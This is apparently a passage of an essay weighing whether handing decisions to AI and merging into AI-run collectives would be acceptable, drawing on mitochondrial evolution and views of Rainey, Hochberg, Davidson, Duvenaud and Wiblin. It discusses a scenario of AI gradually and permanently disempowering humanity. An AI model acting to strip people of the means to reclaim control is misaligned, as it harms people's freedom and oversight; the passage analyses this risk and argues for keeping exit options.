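Mitochondria have flourished in numbers, but as far as anyone knows, they have no feelings or plans, so their bacterial ancestors lost genes and independence without suffering or being deprived of a choice. We therefore can't infer from their history whether becoming a component is good or bad for a being that can suffer and choose.

People can survive without living well or being free. Factory-farmed chickens exist in enormous numbers but live badly, and a well-kept pet may live comfortably but decides very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation. People delegate decisions all the time, so letting AI make decisions would lead to this outcome only if they also lost any realistic means of taking those decisions back.

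Rainey and Hochberg hold that a loss of autonomy need not be undesirable, and their view has some merit. People accept limits on their freedom when they marry, join an orchestra or have surgery, and many are better off for it. Davidson adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

Stability, which Rainey and Hochberg credit to earlier transitions, would not be enough to make a merger with AI acceptable. The merger would need some other merit, such as happier lives or the freedom to leave. In 2023, for example, Rainey imagined human groups organised like beehives, in which one lineage had all the children and everyone else worked to support it. Such groups would be closely integrated, with little conflict among relatives, but Rainey thought them extremely unlikely and said they would be "truly horrific" to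 people alive today.

Asking the members whether they were happy might not settle the matter. If collectives with obedient members founded more new collectives, upbringing or selection could produce people who were content with lives we would reject. Someone who cares only about how life feels could accept that outcome, but someone who values freedom could not, because the contentment would have come from a process that favoured obedience.

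Duvenaud would put off choosing between these views. If people keep control, they can still decide later to hand the future to other beings, whereas a loss of control might be permanent. Wiblin raised the possibility that some things are valuable whatever people believe, and that conscious AI systems have interests of their own. Duvenaud's answer deals better with human uncertainty than with a conflict of interests between people and AI, since people who kept control could use it to neglect the AI.

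Keeping a way out would also make it easier to learn whether life in an AI-run collective was good. If people could leave and support themselves elsewhere, the number who stayed would be some evidence that it was. If nobody had the land or skills to live outside, high membership would not be evidence of a good life, just as the number of mitochondria in a cell is not.
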